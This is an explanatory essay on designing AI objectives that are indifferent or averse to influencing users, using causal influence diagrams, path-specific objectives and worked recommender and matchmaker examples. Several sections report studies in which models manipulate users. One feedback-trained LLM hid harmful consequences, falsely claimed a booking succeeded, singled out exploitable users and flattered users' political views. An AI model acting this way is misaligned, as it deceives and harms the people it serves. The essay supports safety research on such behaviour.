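# Indifference and aversion to influence in objectives meant to prevent AI manipulation

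## Three attitudes an objective can take to influence: reward it, ignore it or count it as a cost

Designers can make the objective of an AI system that deals with people indifferent to influence or averse to it. An objective is the rule that gives a system's behavior a numerical score, and training adjusts the system to raise that score. For a recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos a person sees next, the score might be the number of clicks over a month, and for a chat assistant it might be users' ratings of its replies. Neither rule includes users' opinions or tastes, but both scores depend on them because people click on and approve of what suits the opinions they hold at the time.

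A system scored on how well it pleases a person can raise its score by finding out what the person already likes or by making the person easier to please. An ordinary objective rewards both. An *indifferent* objective has a score that does not depend on how the system changes the person. An *averse* objective penalizes that change. Researchers have proposed both indifferent and averse objectives as protections against manipulation. They are easy to confuse because either can remove a system's incentive to influence people's opinions, but only an averse objective penalizes changes that the system causes without gaining from them.

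### How changing the user can pay

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour has earned reward. Russell says such a system "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable", and can then send you things you will predictably click on. The paper's own example is that if an agitated user's clicks are easier to predict, posts that agitate people will raise the click rate later. Nobody has to plan this, because training strengthens the behaviour however it earned the reward.

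Language models can learn the same thing from ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user was unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences, and far more users went ahead. In another setting, a booking tool failed where the user could not see it, and the model learned to report a successful booking because users who believed the report gave it a thumbs-up.

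Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even when only 2% of users in therapy-like conversations were open to this kind of exploitation. The model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and behaved normally with everyone else. Williams and colleagues concede that the smoking set-up is unrealistic, and no real person gave a rating. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what such a score rewards, but weak evidence of how often real users would respond this way.

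In another of their settings, by contrast, the model could earn a thumbs-up without changing the user. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with whatever they already thought, however extreme. Agreement may still change people. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports findings that sycophantic AI, which tells users what they want to hear, made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The same users rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to come back. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models optimised for users' well-being, attributes the flattery to training data in which raters reward affirmation, so that models drift from emotional support into endorsing what the user believes.

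If the high rating comes from the agreement itself, then the hardening of the user's attitude is *incidental influence*, a by-product from which the system gains nothing. If the score also counts return visits, and people who are more certain return more often, then the system gains from the change in attitude, and the influence is no longer incidental. Ratings alone are not enough to distinguish these two cases, which matters because an indifferent objective works only in the second.

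### Influence and manipulation

*Influence* here means any difference a system makes to a person's preferences or beliefs, compared with a *baseline*, which is how those preferences or beliefs would develop without the system. The term does not imply wrongdoing. A correct bus timetable influences its readers, and so does a recommender that plays someone their first jazz record.

Manipulation is narrower than influence, and its definitions vary. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reserves the term for covert steering, where a system moves a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an aim that it hides from the user. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) avoids a single definition and sets out four axes, which are incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An indifferent objective directly affects incentives and, on one formal account of intention, intent, but not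 covertness or harm. An averse objective penalises influence by its amount, so it penalises the jazz record as well as covert steering unless its measure of influence can separate them. Philosophers and lawmakers disagree about whether a system can manipulate someone without aiming to change them in any way.

### A diagram that locates the incentive

To find out whether an objective pays for changes in the user, researchers draw a *causal influence diagram*. Its nodes are variables and its arrows run from causes to effects, never in a circle. Some nodes stand for the decisions of an agent (here, the AI system), others for its score, and the rest for everything else that matters in the situation. The smallest useful diagram for present purposes has three nodes and three arrows:

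    action → user's preferences → score
    action → score

For a recommender, the action is the choice of posts, the preferences are the user's opinions after seeing them, and the score is the number of clicks. The lower line represents the service the user came for, where good posts get clicks. The upper line represents posts changing the user's opinions, which then affect the number of clicks.

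*Agent Incentives* (2021) introduced the concept of an *instrumental control incentive*, which an agent has over a variable when changing that variable is a means to a higher score. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain it with a thought experiment in which the agent's decision is split into two copies. The first copy affects the world only through the user's preferences, and the second affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects the score, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over the preferences.

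The formal definition, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, restate, follows the same idea. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher expected score. There is an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

    E[ U(Xₐ) | o ] ≠ E[ U | o ]

Here U is the total score, o is what the agent observes before it acts, and Xₐ is the value that X would have had under some alternative action *a*. The left side is the expected score when X takes that value and everything else follows the optimal policy. If this substitution leaves the expected score unchanged, the policy gained nothing from its influence on X.

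The graphical test doesn't require these numbers. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive over X exactly when a directed path, one that follows the arrows, leads from the action through X to the score. Both halves of the path, from action to X and from X to score, are necessary. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mr Jones who waters his lawn and would also like to control the weather. The weather affects the grass, but no arrow leads from his sprinkler to the weather, so he has no such incentive over it. The recommender's diagram contains both halves. As Carey and colleagues point out, a designer can do little about the first half, because posts do affect opinions. The designer can change the second half, which leads from opinions to the score.

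The test can rule out an incentive but can't confirm one. If the path is missing, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers. If the path is there, some choice of numbers will produce the incentive, for instance one that makes each variable on the path copy the one before, but not every choice does. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is, a limitation that Carey (2024) acknowledges in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. The same three arrows fit a weekly newsletter and a persuasive chatbot, but the strength of the incentive depends heavily on the system's power over people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that a system whose output hardly affects anyone has little to gain from trying to change them, while one that can change them easily will often gain.

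Intention is related to the instrumental control incentive but distinct from it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties intention to an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas the incentive concerns what optimal policies would gain or lose by controlling a variable. The same path test applies to both, so a designer who cuts the path through the user's preferences removes both the incentive to change them and, in this formal sense, the intention.

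Incidental influence falls outside both concepts. To cover it, Carey defines an *impact incentive*, which exists when every optimal policy moves a variable more than some chosen distance from where a baseline policy would have left it, whether or not the movement helps the score. The graphical test for it is easier to pass, because the action must affect both the preferences and the score, but the preferences need not affect the score. Deleting the arrow from preferences to score in the small diagram makes an instrumental control incentive impossible, but an impact incentive remains possible.

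### Four objectives in notation

Here *a* is a plan, P(a) is the preferences the user ends up with under that plan, and P₀ is the baseline preferences. S(a, P) is the score of plan *a* with a user whose preferences are P. I(a) is the amount of influence, measured as the distance between P(a) and P₀.

| Objective | The agent picks the plan with the highest |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | S(a, P(a)) |
| Indifferent | S(a, P₀) |
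| Averse, with a penalty | S − λ · I(a) |
| Averse, with a constraint | S, among plans with I(a) ≤ c |

In the last two rows, S can be either the ordinary or the indifferent score. The example below shows that this choice matters.

The indifferent objective scores a plan as if it had left the user's preferences at the baseline. A recommender with this objective gets credit for the clicks that the unchanged user would have given, but not for extra clicks that result from changing the user's preferences. *Path-specific objectives*, which count only the effects of an action that do not pass through a chosen variable, generalize this design. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that the resulting agent does not intend to affect the variable, and that this is different from trying not to affect it.

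The penalty weight λ sets how much score a plan loses for each unit of influence. A constraint instead rules out any plan whose influence exceeds the limit c, however high its score.

Three of the four objectives need P₀, which generally can't be observed once the system has acted. The designer can set P₀ to the user's initial preferences, or forecast how those preferences would have developed under some default behaviour. Carey notes that both indifference and penalties face this difficulty, because the clicks of an unchanged user and the distance from an unchanged user are both counterfactual. For penalties, the designer can partly avoid it by comparing the overall distribution of preferences under the two policies, which an experiment can measure, instead of tracking the counterfactual for each person.

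### Three plans for a news recommender

In this invented example, a news recommender can follow one of three plans for a month. *Neutral* is a balanced digest. *Vivid* covers the same events through dramatic stories, which this user enjoys more from the first day but which also make the user more fearful about crime. *Steer* pushes one line of commentary. The user does not much like it at first, but comes to like it and then clicks on nearly everything.

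Each plan has a direct value, which it would have even if the user's opinions didn't change; an extra value, which comes only through changing them; and an amount by which it changes them.

| Plan | Direct value | Extra value | Influence | Ordinary score | Indifferent score | Indifferent score, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | **8** |
| Vivid | 9 | 0 | 3 | 9 | **9** | 7.5 |
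| Steer | 6 | 5 | 6 | **11** | 6 | 3 |

Under the ordinary objective, Steer scores highest, with 11. If Steer were kept but the user had the opinions that Neutral would have left, the score would fall to 6. The other 5 points come from changing the user's opinions, so by definition the objective creates an instrumental control incentive.

The indifferent objective removes that 5, and Steer drops to last place. This is an improvement, because Steer serves the user worst and succeeds only by changing their opinions. Vivid now wins with 9, but it still shifts the user's opinions by 3. Substituting other opinions would not change Vivid's score, so no instrumental control incentive remains. An impact incentive in Carey's sense does remain, because with Neutral as the baseline policy and a threshold of 2, the only optimal plan exceeds the threshold.

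In this example, influence fell from 6 to 3 when the objective changed, but the indifferent objective does not guarantee a fall. If Vivid had moved the user by 7, the indifferent objective would still have chosen it, and switching from the ordinary objective to the indifferent one would have increased the total influence.

Adding a penalty of λ = 0.5 to the indifferent objective brings Vivid down to 7.5, and Neutral wins with 8. The user loses one unit of direct value, because they would have enjoyed the stories more than the digest. The same penalty is not quite enough when added to the ordinary score, where Steer gets 11 − 3 = 8 and ties with Neutral. There the penalty must also outweigh the gain from the changed opinion, so a smaller penalty is enough if that incentive is removed first. Choosing λ for a real system is much harder, since clicks and changes of opinion have no common unit.

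A limit of 2 units also selects Neutral, with either version of the score, because the other two plans exceed it. The penalty and the limit select the same plan here only because of the numbers used. If Vivid's direct value were 10 instead of 9, the penalty would select Vivid, with a score of 8.5 against Neutral's 8, but the limit would exclude Vivid however high its value. A limit of 3 would allow Vivid and subtract nothing for its 3 units.

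An indifferent objective is weakest when the agent could avoid influence without losing direct value. Suppose an editor finds a way to present the dramatic stories that keeps the direct value at 9 but moves the user by only 1. An indifferent objective scores the two versions equally, so which one the agent follows will depend on accidents of training. Any penalty on influence, however small, would favor the gentler version.

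The penalty also gives the agent an incentive to keep the user close to the baseline. Once influence reduces the score, the diagram again has a path from the agent's action through the user's preferences to the score, this time through the penalty. In the example, Neutral scores 8 under the penalised objective, but it would score 6.5 if its user had the opinions that Vivid would have produced. The agent therefore still has an instrumental control incentive. If the baseline is the user's opinions on the first day of the month, and the user becomes interested in local politics after talking to a neighbour, a recommender with this objective can raise its score by discouraging that interest. A baseline that forecasts such changes reduces the problem, but only as far as those changes can be predicted.

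Carey concludes from this that removing the incentive to influence preferences is the better fit when the worry is deliberate manipulation and people should otherwise be free to change. An indifferent agent gains nothing by preventing other changes. A penalty suits cases where the designer has a clear view of where preferences should stay and wants the system to keep them there. Carey's example is a platform where politically motivated creators draw users towards extremism and the owner wants the recommender to counteract them by suppressing such content.

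## A recommender scored as if its users' opinions had not changed

Researchers discussing online what an indifferent objective would change used the example of a website that suggests up to five posts to a visitor, one at a time. The visitor either clicks the link to a post and is then shown the next link, or leaves the site. At first, the visitor clicks links to cat posts 50% of the time and links to panda posts 40% of the time. But reading a panda post turns the visitor into a panda enthusiast who clicks every later panda link.

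Five cat posts get 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 clicks on average, or about 0.97, because the visitor reaches each link only by clicking all the earlier ones. Five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2, because anyone who clicks the first link clicks all five. If reading about pandas didn't change anyone's opinion of them, the panda posts would get 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.0256 + 0.01024, or about 0.66.

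| Sequence | Expected clicks in fact | Expected clicks with opinions held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | **0.97** |
| Five panda posts | **2.0** | 0.66 |

A recommender that maximises actual clicks shows the pandas. It loses some visitors at the first link but more than makes up for them with later clicks from the visitors it converts. A recommender with the indifferent objective gets no credit for clicks that come from the conversion, so it scores the cats at 0.97 and the pandas at 0.66, and shows the cats. The designer does not have to foresee the panda strategy or write a rule against it.

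This result depends on cats being the better first offer. Suppose, in a variation that is not part of the original example, that the visitor clicks a first panda link 51% of the time instead of 40%. With opinions held fixed, the panda sequence now scores about 1.005, less than 0.04 clicks more than the cats, so the indifferent recommender shows pandas. It converts 51% of its visitors, as the click-maximising recommender does, because both now choose the same posts. The conversion still adds nothing to the indifferent recommender's score, so it counts as incidental influence. A penalty of 0.08 clicks for each converted visitor would be enough to make the recommender show cats again.

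### Frozen models of a user's preferences

Once a visitor has read about pandas, nobody can observe what they would otherwise have clicked, so the designer needs a prediction. *Agent Incentives* proposes training a separate model of the user's preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of the user's actual clicks. The model is frozen, so it does not learn from the user's later behaviour. Changes in the user's opinions therefore don't affect the score, but the choice of posts still does, so the recommender keeps its incentive to find posts that the user would like if their opinions had not changed.

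Whether this works depends on the model's training data. Suppose the designer trains it on the site's ordinary logs, which contain many visitors who read one panda post and then clicked four more. A model that takes earlier posts into account will then predict near-certain clicks on every panda link after the first. Freezing this model doesn't help, because it has already learned how reading the first panda post changes later clicks, and the panda sequence again scores 2.0. *Agent Incentives* therefore requires a model that predicts what the *original* user would click, and suggests training it on posts offered individually. Carey and colleagues had earlier suggested either showing each user a single post or using a model that treats posts as independent of one another. Showing single posts would give the right figure of 40% for pandas, but each visitor would supply only one observation instead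 of up to five. Treating posts as independent requires fewer visitors, but the assumption is false for this visitor. If the logs mix first and later panda links, the model will average their click rates and overrate pandas.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turned this weakness into a formal objection. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way, and they use the same idea to test whether a system's influence is goal-directed. If panda posts bored their readers instead of converting them, a model trained on ordinary logs would see different logs and predict different clicks, and training would produce a recommender that avoided pandas. Because that policy responds to how posts change people, its influence would count as goal-directed. With a model trained on single posts, the first panda link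 would still get 40%, and the policy would stay the same.

The causal influence diagram is the same in both cases and shows no path from changed opinions to the score. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical test for incentives is reliable only when the rules connecting the variables, apart from the agent's own policy, do not depend on one another. Here, the logs make the rule for predicting clicks depend on the rule for how posts change opinions. Farquhar and Everitt, two of the researchers behind the path-specific objective, co-wrote the paper, so the objection partly corrects their own earlier work. The objection doesn't rule out using a frozen model, but a designer can't establish that a particular model has the right property by drawing a diagram of the finished system.

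### Delicate state and the case for indifference

Farquhar and colleagues built a general method around the same idea. They divide the state into a *robust* part, for which a designer can write a sensible reward, and a *delicate* part, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. For a recommender, the cost of video bandwidth might belong to the robust part, since a company knows what it pays. A user's political beliefs would belong to the delicate part.

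A reward can be hard to write for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of the possible states, or it may be wrong for a designer to impose one. A designer may have a ranking in mind but fail to express it. An agent may be able to alter the mechanism that calculates its reward and so disable a penalty for tampering. Sometimes the law forbids the reward, as it might for an agent rewarded for moving the market price of an asset. The designer may also want a division of roles, as when a judge applies the law and ignores the political consequences.

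For user preferences, the lack of a defensible ranking matters most, and it is Farquhar and colleagues' main argument for indifference. To build an objective that steers users towards good preferences, somebody must write down which preferences are good, which they call an "unenviable task". They prefer an agent with no systematic incentive to change users' preferences, but they don't want it to try to hold people constant either. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already warned against preventing people from changing their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

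Krueger and colleagues add that a designer who removes an incentive discourages a whole class of strategies without having to anticipate each one, as a list of forbidden tricks would require.

An indifferent objective still requires somebody to decide what is delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge is a complicated ethical decision. In their recommender simulation, they treat users' preferences as delicate but users' loyalty to the platform as robust, reasoning that a good service may properly earn loyalty. Someone worried about compulsive use of social media could reasonably treat loyalty as delicate too, and the same method would then give the recommender no credit for making people come back.

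### The path-specific objective step by step

A path-specific effect is the part of an action's effect that travels along chosen causal paths. Statisticians use such effects in medicine, for example to separate a drug's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate condition. Farquhar and colleagues use this measurement as an objective, which they calculate for each decision.

1. The designer marks some variables as delicate, here the user's preferences.
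2. The designer chooses a *default action*, which serves as the point of comparison, and assumes a policy for the decisions that come later.
3. A simulation or forecast gives the preferences that would follow from the default action. These are the *imputed* preferences.
4. For each candidate action, the calculation lets everything else respond to the action, keeps the preferences at their imputed values, and adds up the resulting score. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

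In symbols, with *a* for the candidate action, ā for the default action and Z(ā) for the preferences that follow from the default, the path-specific effect of *a* is

    U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā))

The second term is the same for every candidate, so the agent can ignore it and maximise U(a, Z(ā)). This is the indifferent score S(a, P₀) from the earlier table of objectives, with P₀ now defined as the outcome of a default action.

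In the cats and pandas example, if the cat sequence is the default, switching to pandas raises actual clicks from 0.97 to 2.0, a total effect of +1.03. The path-specific effect is 0.66 − 0.97 = −0.31, because pandas are the worse offer for someone who does not yet love them. The objective leaves out the remaining +1.34, which comes from the user coming to love pandas.

Over several time steps, an action can affect the user's preferences in more than one way. A post can change the reader's opinion directly, and it can also make the reader visit more often, so that the extra visits change the opinion. The path-specific objective cuts both routes by removing every arrow into later preferences from the agent's actions or from the robust state. No directed path then runs from the action through the preferences to the score, so the graphical test rules out an instrumental control incentive.

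Everything now rests on the imputed preferences, for which they suggest three sources.

| Source | Imputed preferences | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Those that a trusted default policy would have produced | The designer can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | Those that follow from a rule about how preferences usually develop | The designer knows the usual course of change |
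| Fixed state | Those that the user has at the time of the decision | The designer can record them and expects little change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three and regard the other two as heuristics. A fixed state is easy to explain but goes out of date as people change for reasons of their own. The policy baseline needs a trustworthy default. If the designer had chosen the panda sequence as the default, the imputed visitor would convert after the first post, pandas would score the full 2.0, and the objective would reward the conversion it was meant to discourage.

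Whichever source the designer uses, the imputed preferences must not depend on anything the present action affects. Otherwise the action could change the score through them, and the recommender would again have an incentive to influence users' opinions. The imputed preferences also must not depend on the policy being trained, because the usual proofs that training settles on an optimal policy would then no longer hold.

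### Earlier proposals as special cases

The method covers several designs that other researchers had proposed separately. The frozen preference model and current-reward-function optimisation are both fixed-state baselines. The latter judges future states by the current reward function, so an agent gains nothing by rewriting it. Decoupled approval also protects against tampering, by giving an agent feedback about an action other than the one it took. Farquhar and colleagues read it as a policy baseline in which the default policy is the agent's own, sampled a second time. The method also covers counterfactual reward functions, which depend on what would have happened under some other policy. In 2016, Jessica Taylor had set out the general idea of maximising a quantity while ignoring effects through some channel, mostly for single decisions. Farquhar and colleagues extended it to sequences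 in which the delicate and robust parts affect each other.

Each proposal removes an incentive and then relies on the agent's remaining behaviour not to harm the protected part of the world. Farquhar and colleagues say that earlier work had not acknowledged this assumption.

### Why an experiment cannot in general measure the score

Suppose a site offers pandas first to half its visitors and cats first to the other half. To calculate the path-specific score of pandas, the designer must know who would stay on the site after a panda link and what opinions those same people would have held after a cat link. The designer learns the first from one half of the visitors and the second from the other half, so even a larger sample would not show how the two match up for each person.

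The difficulty is that the visitor's first click affects both the score directly, because a visitor who has left cannot click again, and the visitor's later opinions. The objective must use the click as it would be with pandas for the direct effect, and as it would be with cats for the effect on opinions. A theorem that Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 implies that experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect when a variable has to take two values at once in this way. The problem does not arise for effects over a single time step. For longer sequences, the designer must add assumptions, for instance that the two counterfactual outcomes are independent, or work in a simulator where such assumptions hold by construction.

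Even if the estimate is poor, the agent cannot raise its score by changing users' real preferences, as long as the imputed preferences don't depend on its action. But a poor estimate makes the service worse, because the recommender then chooses posts for an imaginary user who may have little in common with the real one. Farquhar and colleagues also list two problems that come before any estimation. The designer has to choose the variables and arrows in the causal diagram, although it is often unclear how to divide up a real situation. The designer must also be able to observe the delicate state at least in part, which is hard for beliefs.

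### An agent, a person on a path and an ice cream

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the objective in a small invented world. An agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets it there late, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, end | Reward 1, end |
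| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, end |
| Barge the person | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An agent that maximises ordinary reward barges the person into the river, takes the short path and collects 10. The path-specific agent uses a fixed-state baseline, with the person's position as the delicate state. For its first decision, the calculation keeps the person on the path whatever the agent does, so barging and then taking the short path scores nothing. The agent therefore takes the long path and gets 1. Farquhar and colleagues also calculated an "oracle" score, which reflects what the designer really wants by subtracting 11 for barging. The ordinary agent's oracle score is −1 and the path-specific agent's is 1. The designer could have written the penalty into the reward in a world this simple, but the method is meant for cases in which nobody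 knows how to write it.

In another version, the agent takes a random action 10% of the time and occasionally knocks the person into the river by accident. At its next decision, the fixed state is the person's present position, in the river, so the short path now scores 10 and the agent takes it. Its average reward rises to 1.43, while its oracle score is 0.9, slightly below 1 because of the accidents. An agent that refused the short path even after an accident would do worse on the oracle score.

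Farquhar and colleagues regard this responsiveness as desirable in many cases. For example, if a visitor comes to love pandas through a friend, an indifferent recommender that updates its baseline will start to offer that visitor pandas, as most people would want. It will do the same if one of its own posts accidentally caused the change, because the calculation uses only the present state. The objective also gives the recommender no reason to reverse an accidental change.

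Neither path in this world harms anyone, so random error is the only source of incidental influence. The experiment shows that the agent does not use the person as a means. It was not designed to test what happens when the agent's other aims would lead it to harm someone incidentally.

### Hidden incentives and context swapping

Their second experiment does test this, in a recommender simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built two years earlier for a different purpose. Krueger and colleagues wanted to know when training leads an algorithm to exploit *auto-induced distributional shift*, in which the algorithm changes the data it will later receive, for example by making its audience easier to predict. An incentive can exist but be *hidden* from a learner because the training procedure uses only immediate results. A recommender trained to predict only the next click would be one case.

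Krueger and colleagues first used a game in which an agent plays against its own past. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. An agent trained only on its present reward should never cooperate, and with plain training, agents almost always learned not to. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate. The reward had not changed, but the selection step favoured learners whose earlier choices had led to good later rounds. A company that compares several versions of its recommender and keeps the most successful one selects in a similar way, so a recommender trained only on immediate reward may still learn to act for later reward.

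The proposed remedy was *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. Any later benefit from a learner's actions in one copy then goes to the next learner there. In the test games, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

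Context swapping did not noticeably reduce changes in users' interests in the recommender simulation. The simulation has 10 types of user, each with some degree of interest in each of 10 types of article. Users become more loyal and appear more often when the top article matches their interests, and showing them a topic always increases their interest in it. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and by more. Among equally accurate recommenders, the extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues attribute context swapping's failure to the copies becoming different from each other, so that good recommendations in one were bad in another. Farquhar and colleagues add that the learners return to the same copies after a fixed number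 of steps, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

### What the path-specific objective changed in the recommender simulation

Farquhar and colleagues kept the 10 user types and 10 article types and ran the simulation with 100 random seeds, for 2,000 steps each. They applied the path-specific objective to the selection step. Every ten steps, the procedure copied the recommenders that would have done best with users who had imputed preferences, instead of those that had done best with the users they had shaped. They imputed these preferences in three ways. For the policy baseline, they used the preferences that would result from showing articles at random. For the state baseline, they assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly at every step. For the fixed state, they used the preferences from the start of the run.

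All three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary selection, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended, because the designers had not marked it as delicate. The extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping slowed the drift early on because it slowed learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate and led to more drift.

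The preferences still drifted because of how the simulation updates them. Each time users see a topic, their interest in it rises by 0.003, and the simulation then rescales all their interests so that the squares add up to 1. If a user type starts with equal interest in all ten topics, 0.32 each, then 100 articles on a single topic raise that interest to about 0.56 and reduce the others to about 0.28. The update is the same whatever the recommender's reason for choosing the topic. An accurate recommender often shows people their favourite topic, which strengthens their interest in it, so it causes preferences to drift whether or not it has an incentive to change them.

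Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, though in a different direction, because under the same rules showing every topic equally often makes uneven interests more even. In this world, no policy that shows articles can be relied on to leave preferences unchanged. The same would be true of a real site if every post it could recommend changed some opinion.

The experiment is good evidence that selection rewarded influence on preferences and that the path-specific objective removed that reward. It is much weaker evidence of how large either effect would be among real people. Krueger and colleagues describe their simulation as an extremely crude representation of reality, and the remaining drift follows from their assumption that exposure always increases interest. Farquhar and colleagues gave an oracle score for the ice cream but could not give one here, because they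 do not know what a recommender ought to do to people's preferences. They can therefore report that preferences moved less, but not that users were better off.

### Stability

Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if a second condition also holds. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition *stability*, meaning that actions not aimed at the delicate state are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who presses the right spots in the right order, but not for someone who fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. The box is easy to manipulate but stable, so an agent with no interest in opening it can safely handle it.

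They draw a parallel with computing, where safety means protection against accidents and security means protection against attackers. A program that makes users type a command such as "Delete my_repo" before it erases their work prevents accidental deletion but does not stop a malicious user. A secret password would help against both. The path-specific objective suits states that, like this program, are protected against accidents but not against deliberate attack. It removes the system's incentive to influence such a state but does not prevent accidental influence, so it is enough only if accidents are rare or mild.

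Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically and already live among influences that pull in many directions. Their simulation can't test this hypothesis, since its users become more interested in whatever they see. The panda enthusiast is an extreme case of instability, because a single post is enough. Tastes in entertainment, political loyalties and beliefs about one's own health could all differ in stability, and a recommender may affect all of them in one evening.

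A single bad outcome from ordinary behaviour shows that a state is unstable, but nothing comparable shows that it is stable. An agent that can harm a state on purpose could also harm it by taking the same actions for another reason. Stability therefore depends on which actions the agent's other aims lead it to take, and Farquhar and colleagues describe it as contingent, empirical and a matter of degree. Evidence about one recommender may not apply to another that has different posts to choose from or a different measure of success.

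The condition is most likely to fail when the posts that score best for an unchanged user also change the user most. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a person who, given their present view of the world, would be most interested in content that would also radicalise them. A path-specific recommender would show it only because it is interesting. They call such effects incentivised side-effects and leave them to future work.

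## A game matchmaker whose side effects rise with its profit

An indifferent objective can fail even when the designers hold the right variable fixed. Farquhar and colleagues credit Armstrong and Gorman with recognizing in 2021 that a system may systematically influence a protected state without having any incentive to, if that state and the system's score are statistically dependent. The example is a mobile game.

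The game chooses an opponent for each new player. It can pair a novice with a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon, so that the novice loses, blames the defeat on the weapon and buys one. A US patent application published in 2016 covers this kind of matchmaking. The causal diagram is the same as the recommender's, except that the action is the choice of opponent, the preferences are the player's ranking of the weapons, and the score is the money the player spends.

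To remove the incentive to change the player's ranking, the designers score each match by the purchases they would expect if the player still had their original ranking but everything else were as the match left it. This causes a problem because the score still depends on the match's other effects.

### Two swords

Suppose the game sells a wooden spoon, a longsword, and a flaming sword with lights and sound effects. The new player knows that the spoon is useless and the two swords are equally good. The longsword costs $2 and the flaming sword $5 (the prices here are invented). The matchmaker can choose between two equally skilled opponents, one with the longsword and one with the flaming sword, and the new player will lose to either.

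| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player learns | Ranking afterwards | Actual purchase | Predicted purchase with original ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Swords equal | $2 | $2 |
| Flaming sword | Sword | Flaming sword better | **$5** | $2 |

A matchmaker that maximises actual purchases picks the opponent with the flaming sword. The indifferent matchmaker has to predict what a player with sword skills and the original ranking would buy. Its data include many such players, because everyone who loses to a longsword is one. It correctly predicts $2 for both opponents and gains nothing from misleading players.

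But the result is a tie, so the matchmaker may still mislead players for no profit at all.

### A sword and a mace

In a variant of this example, a flaming mace replaces the flaming sword at the same price. The mace and the longsword are again equally good, and the player again knows this, but the two weapons require different techniques. A player who loses to a mace starts to learn how to use one.

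| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player learns | Ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Weapons equal | $2 |
| Mace | Mace | Mace better | $5 |
| Mace, with the original ranking | Mace | Weapons equal | Never observed |

The mace's indifferent score depends on the last row, which describes no player, because every match that teaches the mace also changes the ranking. The matchmaker has to extrapolate, and two different models fit all the data perfectly. If it has learned that players buy what they rank highest, it predicts $2 and the scores tie, as with the swords. If it has learned that players buy what they know how to use, it predicts $5 and pairs every newcomer with a mace.

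Many models between these two fit just as well. Let r be 1 if the player ranks the mace higher and 0 otherwise, let k be 1 if the player has learned the mace and 0 otherwise, and suppose that

    purchase = 2 + a·r + b·k

The observed purchases require only that a + b = 3. With the ranking held at its original value, r is 0 and the predicted purchase after a mace match is 2 + b, so the mace wins whenever b is above zero. A common training method that favours small weights would split the effect evenly, setting a and b to 1.5 each, and predict $3.50. The designers get the result they wanted only if training gives skill a weight of zero or less.

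*Mutual information* measures how much one variable reveals about another. If the matchmaker uses each opponent half the time, skill and ranking share no information in the two-sword game, because the player's skill is the same after either match. In the mace game they share one bit, because each reveals the other. Holding a variable fixed is safe when it is independent of everything else that enters the prediction, as a future coin toss would be, but a player's opinion of a weapon is rarely independent in this way.

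When Carey and colleagues proposed the design, they warned that having no incentive over one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Everitt and colleagues still describe a formal understanding of proxies as an open question. The causal influence diagram doesn't reveal the problem either, because a designer can correctly either draw skill as a separate node or leave it inside the arrow from the match to the purchase.

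### What more data would add

A large game will have a few players who lose to a mace and keep their original ranking. A matchmaker with enough data could learn from them, but they are likely to be unusual people. Suppose 10,000 newcomers meet the mace and all but ten come to overrate it. The prediction for everyone then depends on those ten. If they are artists who never noticed which weapon was stronger and bought the mace for its looks, the matchmaker will predict $5 and push the mace on everybody.

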